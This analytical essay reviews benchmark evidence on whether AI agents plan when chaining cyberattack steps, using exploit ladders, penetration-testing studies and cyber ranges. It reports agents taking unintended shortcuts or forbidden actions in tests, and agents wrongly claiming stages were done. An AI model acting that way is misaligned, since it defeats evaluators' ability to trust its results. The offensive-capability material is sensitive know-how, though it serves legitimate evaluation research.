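Sinha and colleagues told their models which word to look up at every turn, and Meyerson and colleagues put the winning strategy in every prompt. An agent on The Last Ones isn't given the list of 32 steps, so it has to find each step before it can carry it out.

We can write p as c × e, where c is the chance that the agent chooses a suitable next step and e is the chance that it then carries the step out correctly. A value of 0.963 could come from an agent that always chooses a suitable step but carries it out incorrectly 3.7% of the time, or from one that makes no mistakes in execution but chooses wrongly 3.7% of the time. Both agents would complete the same number of attacks.

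A good planner also makes errors, and they compound too, so the formula can correctly describe how success falls with length whether or not agents plan. The step-reliability view is right that a large jump in completed chains may come from a small improvement in p, the success rate per step, so the size of the jump is not evidence of a new ability.

Defenders of the view could say that choosing the next step is just another small task, which the agent does by recognising what usually comes next. This is plausible when the right choice is obvious at the time, but much less so for choices like the historian's day pass, where the option that looks best now causes a failure three steps later. An agent that doesn't look ahead will keep choosing the day pass, however carefully it carries out each step.

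Evaluators could measure how much of a range's difficulty lies in choosing the next step. They could give some agents an ordered list of the stages, without saying how to complete them, and give others only the goal. If both groups did about equally well, the agents' failures would be mostly in execution. If the agents with the list completed many more attacks, choosing the next step would be a large part of the difficulty, and an agent that finished without the list would have shown more than reliable execution.

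## Where chained attempts break down

We can often learn more about an agent's planning from a failed run than from a successful one, because the way an agent fails depends on what it lacks. Failures fall roughly into five kinds, and the historian from the archive could fail in any of these ways.

| Kind of failure | In the archive | Does it count against planning? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | She can't read the old handwriting in the catalogue | No |
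| Wrong subgoal | She takes the day pass | Yes |
| Lost state | She forgets the box number and has to look it up again | Partly |
| Premature stopping | A clerk can't find the box, and she goes home without asking about other copies | Partly |
| Refusal | She decides that copying the document would be wrong | No |

Lost state is hard to classify. A plan is of little use to an agent that has lost track of which steps it has done, but this often happens because the harness has shortened the agent's record of the run, which a better harness might fix. Stopping early is good planning if the task is hopeless, but an agent that drops a feasible task has misjudged what it could achieve or lacked persistence.

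How a run ended is easier to record than why it failed, and the ending can be misleading about the cause. *Reveree* (2026) covers agents that work out how a program operates without seeing its source code. Of 852 failed runs, 50% used up their budget, 25% ended when the agent gave up, and 19% reached a cap on rounds of planning. These endings varied greatly by agent. Codex gave up in 98% of its failures, while agents based on GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 used up their budgets in about 70% of theirs.

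The agents failed mainly because they didn't understand the program well enough. They had usually worked out its broad structure but not the details they needed. When the researchers relaxed a limit, some runs succeeded, but the rest used up the larger allowance or hit another limit. Many of these failures therefore came from a missing skill, even when the agent appeared to have given up or run out of time.

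### The step where most exploits stop

ExploitBench's tiers show how far each failed exploit got. We can take the flaws on which an agent reached one tier and calculate the share on which it also reached the next. This conditional rate shows how hard each step is for agents that have got that far. The table uses the counts that Lee and Brumley published for the best of three runs on each flaw. Both models reached the flawed code every time.

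| Step | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sets off the flaw | 37 of 41 (90%) | 27 of 41 (66%) |
| Builds a primitive inside the engine's protected area | 35 of 37 (95%) | 13 of 27 (48%) |
| Builds a primitive that reaches outside it | 21 of 35 (60%) | 2 of 13 (15%) |
| Controls what the program does next | 18 of 21 (86%) | 1 of 2 |
| Runs code of its own choosing | 18 of 18 | 0 of 1 |

Mythos Preview failed to complete an exploit for 23 flaws, and on 14 of those it got stuck at the third step, which leads out of the protected area. If it had passed that step as often as the one before, it would have completed about 28 exploits instead of 18. GPT-5.5 failed on 14 flaws at each of the first two steps and 11 at the third, but its success rate dropped most sharply at the third. The other seven public models had 41 chances to pass that step, counting each model and flaw separately, and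 never did.

Mythos Preview reached the third tier on 35 flaws and went on to the second tier on 21 of them, or 60%. Lee and Brumley put the chance of this step at "essentially 1" and describe the model as having no boundary inside the ladder. But their figure covers only the 21 flaws on which it had already reached the second tier, so it has to be 1.

The results are even worse for individual runs. Mythos Preview built a primitive inside the protected area in 99 of its 123 runs, and got outside the area in 41 of those 99 (41%). The runs that got out did so at turn 206 of 300 on average, so the turn limit may have stopped some slower runs before they could.

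These rates are based on the assumption that an agent climbs the tiers in order, which is mostly but not always true. In one run that Lee and Brumley describe, Mythos Preview built primitives before it made the program crash. An agent also needs only one of a tier's flags to be counted in that tier, so it can reach the second tier with a much weaker set of primitives than it needs to go further.

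Mythos Preview seldom failed once it had passed the difficult step, which suggests that a general inability to organise long work is not the cause. If it were, we would expect more failures towards the end of the chain. The difficult step requires an agent to defeat a defence designed to contain this kind of attack, so agents may fail there because they lack a particular piece of knowledge.

ExploitGym provides some support for this explanation. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 exploited 27 of the V8 flaws with standard defences off, but only 3 of those 27 with the defences, including the protected area, turned on. Mythos Preview's total fell from 38 to 17. GPT-5.5 could evidently complete exploits in this engine without the barrier, although removing a barrier also shortens the chain.

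An agent that gets stuck at a difficult step may still have planned badly, if it chose the wrong primitive earlier. Flag counts can't distinguish this from missing knowledge. To tell the two apart, someone would have to check whether the stuck agents had passed over a more useful primitive.

### Stopping with budget left

Lee and Brumley considered whether the public models needed more turns. They found that runs stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left, rather than clustering at the 300-turn limit, and took this as a sign that the models had reached the limit of their reasoning. But agents that give up too soon would also leave turns unused.

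In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) measured how often agents stop on their own. They ran two downloadable models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, three times on each ExploitBench flaw, with a limit of 2,000 turns per run. The agent stopped acting, for example by declaring that it was finished or stuck, in 119 of DeepSeek's 123 ordinary runs (97%) and 114 of MiMo's 123 (93%). The remaining runs ended because of technical errors or limits on text length, and none of the 246 runs reached the turn limit.

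Continuing runs after the models first stopped raised both models' average scores from about 3 flags out of 16 to about 5. Among the continued runs that Kang and colleagues analysed, DeepSeek earned at least one more flag in 53 of 116, and MiMo in 22 of 41.

About half of the first stops were clearly premature. The others may have been too, since a better attempt might have succeeded where the agent made no further progress. Both models made further progress more often on flaws that Mythos Preview had fully exploited. DeepSeek gained flags after stopping in 56% of its runs on those flaws and 35% of its runs on the rest, and MiMo did so in 66% and 40%. An agent that recognised hopeless tasks well would keep working on the feasible ones, but both models often stopped early on them.

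Kang and colleagues also found that in 83% of DeepSeek's continued runs and 49% of MiMo's, the agent wrote in its notes that at least one capability was impossible. For each capability on each flaw, they compared runs where the agent had made this judgement with runs where it had not. DeepSeek went on to achieve the capability in 10.6% of cases where it had judged it impossible, against 21.8% where it had not. For MiMo, the rates were 13.7% and 28.7%.

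The comparison may overstate the harm done by judging a capability impossible. Kang and colleagues counted only successes that came after the judgement in runs that had one, but counted successes at any point in runs that didn't. An agent that gained a capability quickly would have had no reason to call it impossible, so its success could count only toward the runs without a judgement.

It is also uncertain whether declaring something impossible causes an agent to fail. An agent whose run is going badly is more likely both to make such a judgement and to fail, even if the judgement has no effect. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question open. They found that agents stopped again sooner when their notes contained such a judgement, after an average of 66 turns instead of 116 for DeepSeek and 81 instead of 109 for MiMo, but a stalled run could also produce this pattern.

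But some of the judgements were clearly wrong. In 43 cases DeepSeek achieved a capability it had declared impossible, and MiMo did so in 18. These are planning errors in a fairly strict sense, because an agent can't choose its subgoals well if it has wrongly ruled some out. A more persistent agent would also have corrected them sometimes, without being any better at planning.

Claude Opus 4.7 also stopped early, often concluding that its ExploitGym flaw was unexploitable. It worked for an average of 14 minutes per task out of the two hours available. Its successful runs took 22 minutes, so it typically gave up on a flaw in less time than it needed to exploit one. The older Claude Opus 4.6 worked for 67 minutes on average and exploited about twice as many flaws, but nearly all of its successes came in the first half hour, so the extra time helped little.

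Even GPT-5.5 often stopped early. It ran out of time on 36% of tasks and obtained the secret string on 23%, so at least 40% of its runs ended before the time limit without success. Stopping may have been the right choice in some of those runs, if the flaw was impossible to exploit.

### Refusals and broken equipment

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 refused 36 of 898 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23. The researchers had arranged for the developers to turn off the filters that normally block such requests, so these refusals came from the models' training. The refusals made little difference to the ranking. Even if GPT-5.4 had succeeded on all 36 tasks it refused, its total would have been 90, below GPT-5.5's 120.

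The filters have a much larger effect. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked the agent before its first tool call on 88% of tasks, and it made no progress towards an exploit on the rest. Someone who saw only those scores might conclude that GPT-5.5 can't plan an attack.

Other failures come from the network or tools rather than the model. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran Claude Opus 4.5 ten times against a commercial practice network of 15 machines and 27 flags. Eight of the ten runs ended with one flag or none because a network connection dropped or a tool hung, so an average over all ten would reflect these faults more than the agent's ability. The best run captured eight flags.

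In long sessions, the agents sometimes paused to wait for instructions, although the researchers intended them to work alone. They resumed when an operator told them to continue. Without an operator, such a pause would have looked like another case of an agent giving up.

### Losing track of earlier findings

Agents can lose information during long runs. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of a run gets too long, the harness usually replaces older parts with a summary. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw this happen to Claude Opus 4.6 in sessions of more than eight hours. The summaries left out login details and network information, so the agent rescanned machines and retried routes it had already completed. Saving important findings to files reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

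An agent in this position may have had a good plan and lost the information it needed to follow it. But a good planner should lose less, because deciding what to write down involves anticipating what later steps will need.

Similar failures occur in shorter runs. In *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025), agents repeated subtasks they had finished, and information from early exploration never reached the component that attempted the exploit. The second failure was partly due to how the researchers had connected the components, and passing results between components in a structured form helped.

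*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) compares automated systems for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses). One task required the agent to combine several flaws. Some systems found every important flaw but never combined them, while others tried to combine them and went wrong partway through. According to the paper, keeping explicit records of what each discovery made possible helped systems complete the chain. So at least some of the failures that looked like an inability to plan came from poor record-keeping.

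But better memory does not always help. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) tested an additional memory layer on two penetration-testing agents, and neither improved. In the more advanced agent's runs, the planner never lost access to a finding, so the extra memory had nothing to restore. The failures the researchers could inspect looked more like "a failure to commit", because the record contained evidence of a way forward that went unused.

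This is among the most direct evidence of failed planning in these studies, because the agent had the information and did not act on it. The evidence probably applies mainly to weaker agents. The more advanced agent finished every attack chain, while the older agent, which used a downloadable model, completed about half of the subtasks on the machines it failed to break into. The agents differed in both model and harness, and the researchers could not say which caused the gap.

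### Missing knowledge or a bad plan?

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) is the clearest attempt to separate lack of skill from poor organisation. It attributes 42% of failures to capability gaps, in which the agent describes the right approach but can't carry it out, for example because it misuses a tool. It attributes the other 58% to poor search strategy or losing track of progress, problems that persist even when the agent has the tools and knowledge it needs.

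In a test of this distinction, an agent's success rate rose from 27% to 38% after it received the tool instructions it had been missing. The benchmark's tasks typically take one to three steps. Capability gaps caused most failures on short tasks like these, while most failures on tasks of more than five steps fell into the other category.

We would expect that shift if long chains demand planning that short tasks do not. However, the larger category combines wrong subgoals with lost state, so at most 58% of failures count against planning in a strict sense. The method also counts an agent as knowing the right approach when it describes one, but Oota and colleagues found that agents often don't follow the plans they declare.

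Two systems can fail the same tasks for different reasons. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) analyses failures by VulnBot and Intentest. VulnBot sometimes declared a stage complete when it had only worked out how to do it. It also repeated finished stages, missed important signals in long outputs, and on longer tasks began to doubt flags it had already captured. Its failed runs averaged about 33 of the 40 rounds allowed, so it did not run out of budget.

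Intentest failed on only a few tasks, mostly expert-level ones that required combining several flaws and knowing how a particular piece of software worked internally. *Staying on the Attack Path* attributes these failures to the difficulty of the tasks, not to a defect in reasoning. This may be right, but when a task requires both special knowledge and a chain of flaws, a failure doesn't show which requirement the agent couldn't meet. A better test would be to give the agent the missing knowledge and see whether it could then build the chain.

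Exploration makes it even harder to tell a lack of skill from a bad choice of subgoals. On one simulated network of 30 machines, with no defender present, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' agent captured 20 flags but never found the way into the area that held the other ten. The agent lacked skill if it looked in the right place and missed the opening, but it chose its subgoals badly if it never looked because it was busy elsewhere.

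### The same flaws, alone and in a chain

Comparing single tasks with chains made from the same tasks can show whether chaining itself causes failures. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this comparison. It uses 17 known flaws in web software as single tasks. It also combines flaws from this set into networks where the agent can reach every target directly, and into five chains where breaking into one target opens the way to the next. The table shows each model's score out of 1, allowing five attempts at each task. Scores for networks and chains appear to include partial credit.

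| Model | Single flaws | Separate targets on a network | Chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| o4-mini | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GPT-5-mini's score on chains may be a mistake. It would have to be about 0.12 to match the overall score that Liu and colleagues report for the model.

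The models did worse on chains than on single flaws, and Liu and colleagues see this as a weakness in long-range planning. But scores had already fallen when several targets were available at once without a chain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no worse when it had to attack the targets in sequence. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini did worse, so chaining may have added to their difficulty.

Some decline on chains is inevitable, because an agent that fails at the first target never gets to try the next. We can estimate how much this explains. Each chain has three flaws, so suppose that each is worth a third of the score and is as hard as an average single flaw. An agent that succeeds on a share p of single flaws should then score about

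(p + p² + p³)/3

The formula predicts 0.22 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, slightly below its actual score of 0.27, and 0.14 each for Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini. Over the 15 flaws in the five chains, it predicts about seven successes for the three models together, while their actual scores correspond to five. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be luck.

Liu and colleagues' set-up also made the chains harder in ways unrelated to planning. Agents had up to 80 steps for a single flaw but only 150 for a whole chain, or about 50 per flaw. Qwen3-32B had a context window of only 32,000 tokens, and Liu and colleagues say that models with windows this small often exceeded them and stopped. In one chain, agents broke into the first server but failed to move further into the network, which requires skills that the single-flaw tasks didn't test.

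All these models are now old, but *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* still concluded in July 2026 that agents that can do single steps well cannot necessarily complete a full chain. It found success rates below 10% on the most realistic tests with several machines. It also calculated that the average of the best reported scores fell from 30% in 2023 to below 15% in 2025 and 2026, though that fall mostly reflects harder benchmarks. The Astra models' results on AISI's Zero Energy range have since made the survey's account of what agents can do out of date.

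As agents improve, the failures worth studying occur on harder tasks. GPT-6 Astra left 140 of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges unsolved. Sorting those failures by cause would reveal more about how current agents plan than the records of models that struggled to exploit three web flaws in a row.

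## Whether success comes from planning or from search

Changing an agent's conditions can reveal more about whether it plans than reading its logs. Researchers have varied agents' spending limits, feedback and guidance, though some of the most useful experiments didn't involve cyberattacks.

Planning usually involves some search, as when a chess player tries out moves in her head before touching a piece. The difference is that a planning agent rules out bad options by working out their consequences, while an agent that only searches has to act on an option to find out whether it works. Most agents probably do some of both. Even Heelan, who describes exploit work as search, thinks it requires a model that can "make sensible decisions that move the search forward".

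For an agent at either extreme, we would expect roughly the following.

| Change in conditions | An agent that mostly plans | An agent that mostly searches |
|---|---|---|
| Larger budget | Succeeds more, because longer tasks fit | Succeeds more, because it can try more options |
| Same budget, split into short runs | Succeeds less, because it loses its progress | Does about as well |
| Less feedback | Loses a little | Loses a lot |
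| An outside plan | Gains little | Gains a lot, because it has fewer options to try |

### Larger budgets

Agents do much better with more tokens. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, based on 291 tasks and tests with ten security professionals. GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% time horizon rose from 3.1 hours with two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million.

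AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a similar effect for the best models on its self-contained cyber tasks. Those models' 80% horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the budget went from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

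Either planning or search could let an agent solve one more task each time its budget doubles. Suppose an agent guesses at random, and four tasks need about 1, 2, 4 and 8 guesses. Each doubling of the budget lets it solve one more task. Suppose instead that an agent plans perfectly, but the tasks take 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours of work. Each doubling again adds one task, so we can't tell from the shape of the curve of tasks solved against budget whether the agent plans or searches.

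The size of the gains rules out completely blind search. If an agent had ten options at each step and got no feedback until the end, each extra step would multiply the number of tries needed by ten, so five times the token budget would not be enough for even one more step. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon more than tripled with five times the budget, and AISI's estimate rose sevenfold with twenty times the budget. Doubling the task length therefore took roughly two and a half to three times as many tokens.

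AISI also compared the length of each task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it, across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks. The relationship was a power law with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1, so a task twice as long needed up to twice as many tokens. The rise is steeper in AISI's rounded examples, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. Both rates of growth are far below what blind search would produce. However, the comparison leaves out tasks that no agent solved, which may be the ones that would have required an enormous search.

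The turn counts in ExploitBench also look more like steady work than a search whose length multiplies with every step. Lee and Brumley write that each step up their ladder takes roughly ten times as many turns as the last, but their averages for Mythos Preview rise much more slowly. On average, it first reached the flawed code at turn 63, built a primitive inside the protected area at turn 139 and got outside the area at turn 206. However, these averages cover different sets of runs, and the limit of 300 turns excludes any slower successes.

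This leaves two possible explanations, planning and search with feedback along the way. The arithmetic for the domain-skill view showed that an agent can keep a search short just by checking each step separately.

### When more budget stops helping

A plateau in an agent's successes is usually more informative than a rise. An agent that kept trying new options would still succeed occasionally as long as some of the remaining tasks were possible. If it stops succeeding with budget left, it lacks something that more of the same effort won't provide.

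In the ExploitGym runs with a six-hour limit, Claude Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 exploits within 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well after two hours. Many of the flaws that Opus 4.6 failed to exploit must have been exploitable, since Mythos Preview exploited ten times as many in the two-hour test. Effort was similar in that test, where Wang and colleagues recorded an average of 286 calls to the model per task for Opus 4.6 and 289 for Mythos Preview.

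The amount of search therefore can't explain the difference in results. Mythos Preview must have made better use of each call, whether through better planning, more knowledge or fewer mistakes. Wang and colleagues think Opus 4.6 lacked the capacity for sustained reasoning, but a lack of specific knowledge about exploits could have produced the same plateau.

An agent that runs out of tokens would not necessarily succeed with more. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an anonymous model that hit its token limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but the researchers estimated that a much larger budget would have raised its success rate by a negligible amount. The model was apparently spending its tokens on attempts that were making no progress.

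AISI similarly explains older models' plateaus by saying that the models struggled to track their progress, recover from failures and plan over long horizons. It also says that as the token budget grows, the cost per success falls at first because agents get enough tokens to finish. The cost then rises because the extra tokens go to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal error or followed a useless path. Since November 2025, new models have been able to make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed.

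The best models may be reaching their own plateaus on the older tests. AISI expected performance on its ranges to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a later AISI paper, found that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had already levelled off on The Last Ones, while three of the other four models were still improving. Mythos Preview was completing most of the 32 steps by then, so it had little room to improve, but more tokens alone apparently weren't enough to finish the remaining runs.

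Extra budget also helps less with some kinds of work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares Cybench with BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work. On Cybench, agents with larger budgets generally explored for longer and had more chances to recover from mistakes. On BOTS v1, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score while spending less than some other models. In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026) assumes that, on most tasks today, the benefits of extra spending diminish sooner for agents than for people. If agents were good general planners, we might expect them to make better use of extra time on work where they can't simply try things.

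### One long run or ten short ones

Splitting an agent's budget across several short runs is a better test than increasing it. An agent that makes independent guesses is as likely to succeed in ten runs of ten guesses as in one run of a hundred, but an agent that builds on its earlier work should do worse with the short runs, because each one starts from nothing.

AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* makes this comparison for six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. It counts the ten short runs as a success if any of them succeeded.

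| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to existing software) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 50.1% | 78.4% |

At the largest budgets, fresh starts helped a great deal with the exam questions and medical conversations, where an agent answers without tools. On the three benchmarks where the agent works with tools over many turns, ten short runs were slightly better at the largest budget and worse at most smaller ones. An attempt at one of these tasks is useful only if it gets far enough into the task.

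Newer models gained less from fresh starts on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run than with ten short ones, even at the largest budget. This is some evidence that models have improved by using long runs well and not just by guessing more. But newer models tend to start from higher scores, which leaves less room for extra attempts to help, and the FrontierMath comparison used only 12 problems.

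This experiment did not include cyber tasks, but other AISI results allow a rough version of it for The Last Ones. AISI reports that no model finished this range with fewer than 30 million tokens, so ten separate attempts with 10 million tokens each would presumably all have failed. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint finished 6 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens each. Success on this range therefore depends on accumulating progress within a single attempt.

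But progress can accumulate without planning. The historian who took the day pass lost a day, but she knew about the named pass on her next visit. An agent that tries things and remembers what happened would also do worse if someone kept wiping its memory. So would an agent working through a long checklist, simply because it would run out of time.

AISI's researchers also found that, on four of six benchmarks, newer models needed fewer tokens for tasks they could solve. The effect was largest on the cyber tasks, where newer models also solved harder tasks and did so more consistently. If they had improved only by searching more, they would have needed more tokens for each task. They seem to be choosing better options earlier, because they plan better or because they recognise more kinds of problem.

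### Telling the agent whether it is right

The same paper tested the effect of feedback. Agents could submit answers repeatedly, and the researchers either told them whether each answer was right or only acknowledged receiving it.

On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with feedback and 9 without it. Models kept benefiting from extra submissions until about the twelfth or thirteenth. This looks very much like search, since an agent told that its answer is wrong can rule it out and try another.

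Feedback made less difference on SWE-Bench Pro, where the gains were 16 points with it and 13 without. On TerminalBench and FrontierMath it had no statistically significant effect on eventual success. In these tasks the agent can still run its own code and see what happens, so the researchers withheld only part of the feedback. That may be why the effect was smaller than might be expected if the agent mostly searched.

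As in TerminalBench, withholding the grader's verdict from an agent doing exploit work would change little if the agent could still test an exploit on its own copy of the program. A stronger test of planning would remove the copy or delay every result for many turns. An agent that works out consequences in advance should lose less performance from either change than one that relies on trial and error.

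### Coaching and outside plans

Lee and Brumley's coaching in ExploitBench consisted of three reminders, none of which contained technical advice. The first, sent after fifty turns without a submission, was to submit whatever the agent had. The second, sent when a quarter of the turns remained, was to concentrate on the best result the agent could still reach instead of starting anything new. The third, sent if the agent stopped early, was to continue.

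The reminders raised GPT-5.5's count of flaws at tier 3 (primitives inside the protected area) from 13 to 22, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's count halved. Connection failures, which ended runs early, also became about three times as common for Gemini. Its runs reached the flawed code on only 29 flaws with the reminders, compared with 40 without them. Reminding an agent to submit its work shouldn't make it worse at reading code, so the connection failures probably caused much of Gemini's drop.

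GPT-5.5's gain has at least two possible explanations. Coaching may have made up for how poorly it planned its time, or it may already have built some of the primitives without submitting them. In OpenAI's own harness, without the coaching reminders, it reached the same tier on 20 flaws. Neither set-up helped it much with the later steps, and it got outside the protected area on only one flaw.

With coaching, Mythos Preview got outside the protected area on 27 flaws, compared with 21 without it, but completed exploits on only 16, compared with 18. The instruction to consolidate may have made it less likely to attempt the final step, though a difference of two flaws could also be chance. Either way, Mythos Preview could finish chains without someone else managing its time.

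Giving an agent a plan would be a more direct test. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* suggests that a plan would have helped GPT-5.2-Codex, which had the individual techniques it needed for long scenarios but could not reliably order and adapt them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the later model completed some of these scenarios. This looks like an improvement in planning, since Irregular had identified ordering and adapting the steps as the earlier model's weakness. It could also reflect better execution, because GPT-5.4-Thinking did better on most kinds of short task too.

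Outside security, researchers have supplied plans in several ways. Chen and colleagues describe LLM+P, in which the language model translates a problem into formal terms and a conventional planning program solves it. Plan-and-Act trains one model to plan and another to carry out the plan, which closed much of the performance gap on long web tasks. When there are too many possible actions to list, some researchers have the agent plan with broad types of action and fill in the details later.

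These methods would hardly be worthwhile if the models already planned well without help. But many of the models are old, and more structure doesn't always improve results. Chen and colleagues also cite work in which splitting a task into smaller steps made the instructions for each step less suitable. In another study they cite, agents that wrote a complete plan and revised it as needed were as accurate as agents that decided step by step, and used between a third and half as many tokens. The tasks in that study involved well-defined data, so a plan made at the start usually remained valid. An attacker in an unfamiliar network has much less information to base a plan on.

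### Getting in another way

Every model in ExploitGym sometimes reached the secret string without using the assigned flaw. The table uses the counts from Wang and colleagues.

| Model | Times it got the string | By another route |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 226 | 69 (31%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 90 (43%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 11 (17%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 21 (58%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 6 (33%) |
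| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 7 (64%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 2 (22%) |

One can see this as flexible replanning, since an agent that switches to a better route changes a subgoal while keeping the final goal. This description best fits the few runs in which an agent gave up on one flaw and looked for a completely different one.

The switches can also be read as opportunism. In most of them, the agent moved to a more useful flaw that it happened to notice nearby, such as one in a similar piece of code with weaker checks. An agent with good judgement about flaws could do this without thinking about later steps. Wang and colleagues add that agents may already know about flaws in older versions of the software, so some of the switches may have come from memory.

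I think opportunism is the likelier explanation for most of these cases, because weak models switched too. If changing route were mainly a sign of good planning, the better models should do it more. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 had the highest shares, while GPT-5.4, the third-best model, had the lowest. A weak model probably succeeds mostly on software with an easy way in, and that way is often not the assigned flaw.

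Even the runs that look most like replanning included some plain search. After giving up on the assigned flaw, a few agents looked for new ones by fuzzing, the method that found most of Mayhem's bugs in the 2016 contest. Changing the subgoal was a planning decision, but fuzzing needs very little foresight.

Agents have taken advantage of lucky finds in other tests as well. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by building on progress a different model had left on the target. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in an AISI study sometimes left the intended route for shortcuts or forbidden actions. When a test contains an unintended shortcut, completing the task may be only weak evidence that an agent can carry out the chain the designers had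 in mind.

Guessing from familiar patterns can work better than exploring a target systematically. *Watching Agents Work*, an article by the security company ProjectDiscovery, found that models that guessed this way almost always got the answer, and did so faster and more cheaply than by systematic exploration. They needed neither a long plan nor a long search. The models that failed had usually reasoned about the right method but never tried it.

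### Planning puzzles

Researchers have also tested planning on its own, using problems that state every possible action and its effects. Computers have solved such problems for decades with classical planners, programs that search through possible sequences of actions before any action is carried out. Early language models did badly on these problems.

Some language models can now match classical planners on planning tasks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new tasks, so they could not have memorised the answers. The tasks were based on a recent planning competition, and a program checked every solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best classical planner, and GPT-5 did about as well as the classical planners.

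Performance fell when the researchers replaced the meaningful names in the tasks with uninformative ones, although Gemini 3.1 Pro remained competitive with the best planners. *GenePlan* (2026) found a larger effect with the older GPT-4o models. Its system has a language model write planning programs, then keeps and varies the better ones. On a scale where 1 matches the best known plan, these programs averaged 0.91, against 0.93 for a leading classical planner with a 30-minute limit. Without meaningful names, the model had great difficulty writing working programs. A model's planning evidently draws on its knowledge of the things named in the task, which would help it in security and other well-documented fields.

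Gemini 3.1 Pro's results make it harder to treat exploit chains as a measure of planning. The model outperformed the classical planners on these puzzles but exploited only 12 of ExploitGym's 898 flaws, so formal planning ability is clearly not enough for exploit work. The puzzles specify which actions are possible and what they do, but an exploit developer has to discover this. The large differences between models on exploits may therefore come mostly from how well they understand software, even if every successful model also has to plan.

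The formal definition of a valid plan also applies to network attacks. The state consists of which machines the attacker controls and what the attacker knows, and the goal is any state in which the attacker controls the target.

How much planning this requires depends on whether an action can make things worse. If the archive's passes never expired and visitors could return as often as they liked, the historian could collect every pass and piece of information available to her, in any order, and eventually have what she needed. With N things to gain and M possible actions, she would need at most N rounds of trying every action, or N × M tries. A poor choice might waste time, but it would never leave her stuck. The day pass caused trouble only because choosing it closed off something she needed later.

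An undefended cyber range is closer to the archive where passes never expire, because a poor choice usually wastes only tokens. Agents can still lose progress by breaking something, and there may be far too many possible actions to try them all. On such a range, good planning should affect how much time and how many tokens an agent needs to finish more than whether it can finish. For example, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra were equally successful on AISI's Zero Energy range, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took little more than a third of the time. The newer model may have planned better, or it may have worked faster. Counting the dead ends in each run would help to tell which.

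## Whether the ability carries over to other work

If agents finish exploit chains because they can plan, they should also do well at long tasks unrelated to security. Much of the evidence on this is about how fast agents improve at a kind of work, not how long a task they can already finish. AISI's cyber time horizon doubled every 4.7 months, and the software horizon it derived from METR's data doubled every 4.2 months. Those rates would be just as close if agents could do a day of programming but only a minute of security work, so task lengths need to be compared separately.

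### Growth and level in different fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses nine existing benchmarks to compare domains. It estimates how long people need for the tasks in each benchmark and fits curves much like the one METR uses for software.

| Kind of work | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests, science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
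| Using websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | About the same |
| Driving (Tesla's system) | Derived from distance between driver interventions | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful estimate | No meaningful estimate |

The software figures are now far too low, but the pattern is still useful. Suppose a field's horizon after T months is

h(T) = h₀ × 2^(T/d)

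where h₀ is the horizon at the start and d is the doubling time. If two fields have the same d, the ratio between their horizons never changes. A fiftyfold gap is about 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use would be nearly two years behind software. METR also puts the lag at about two years.

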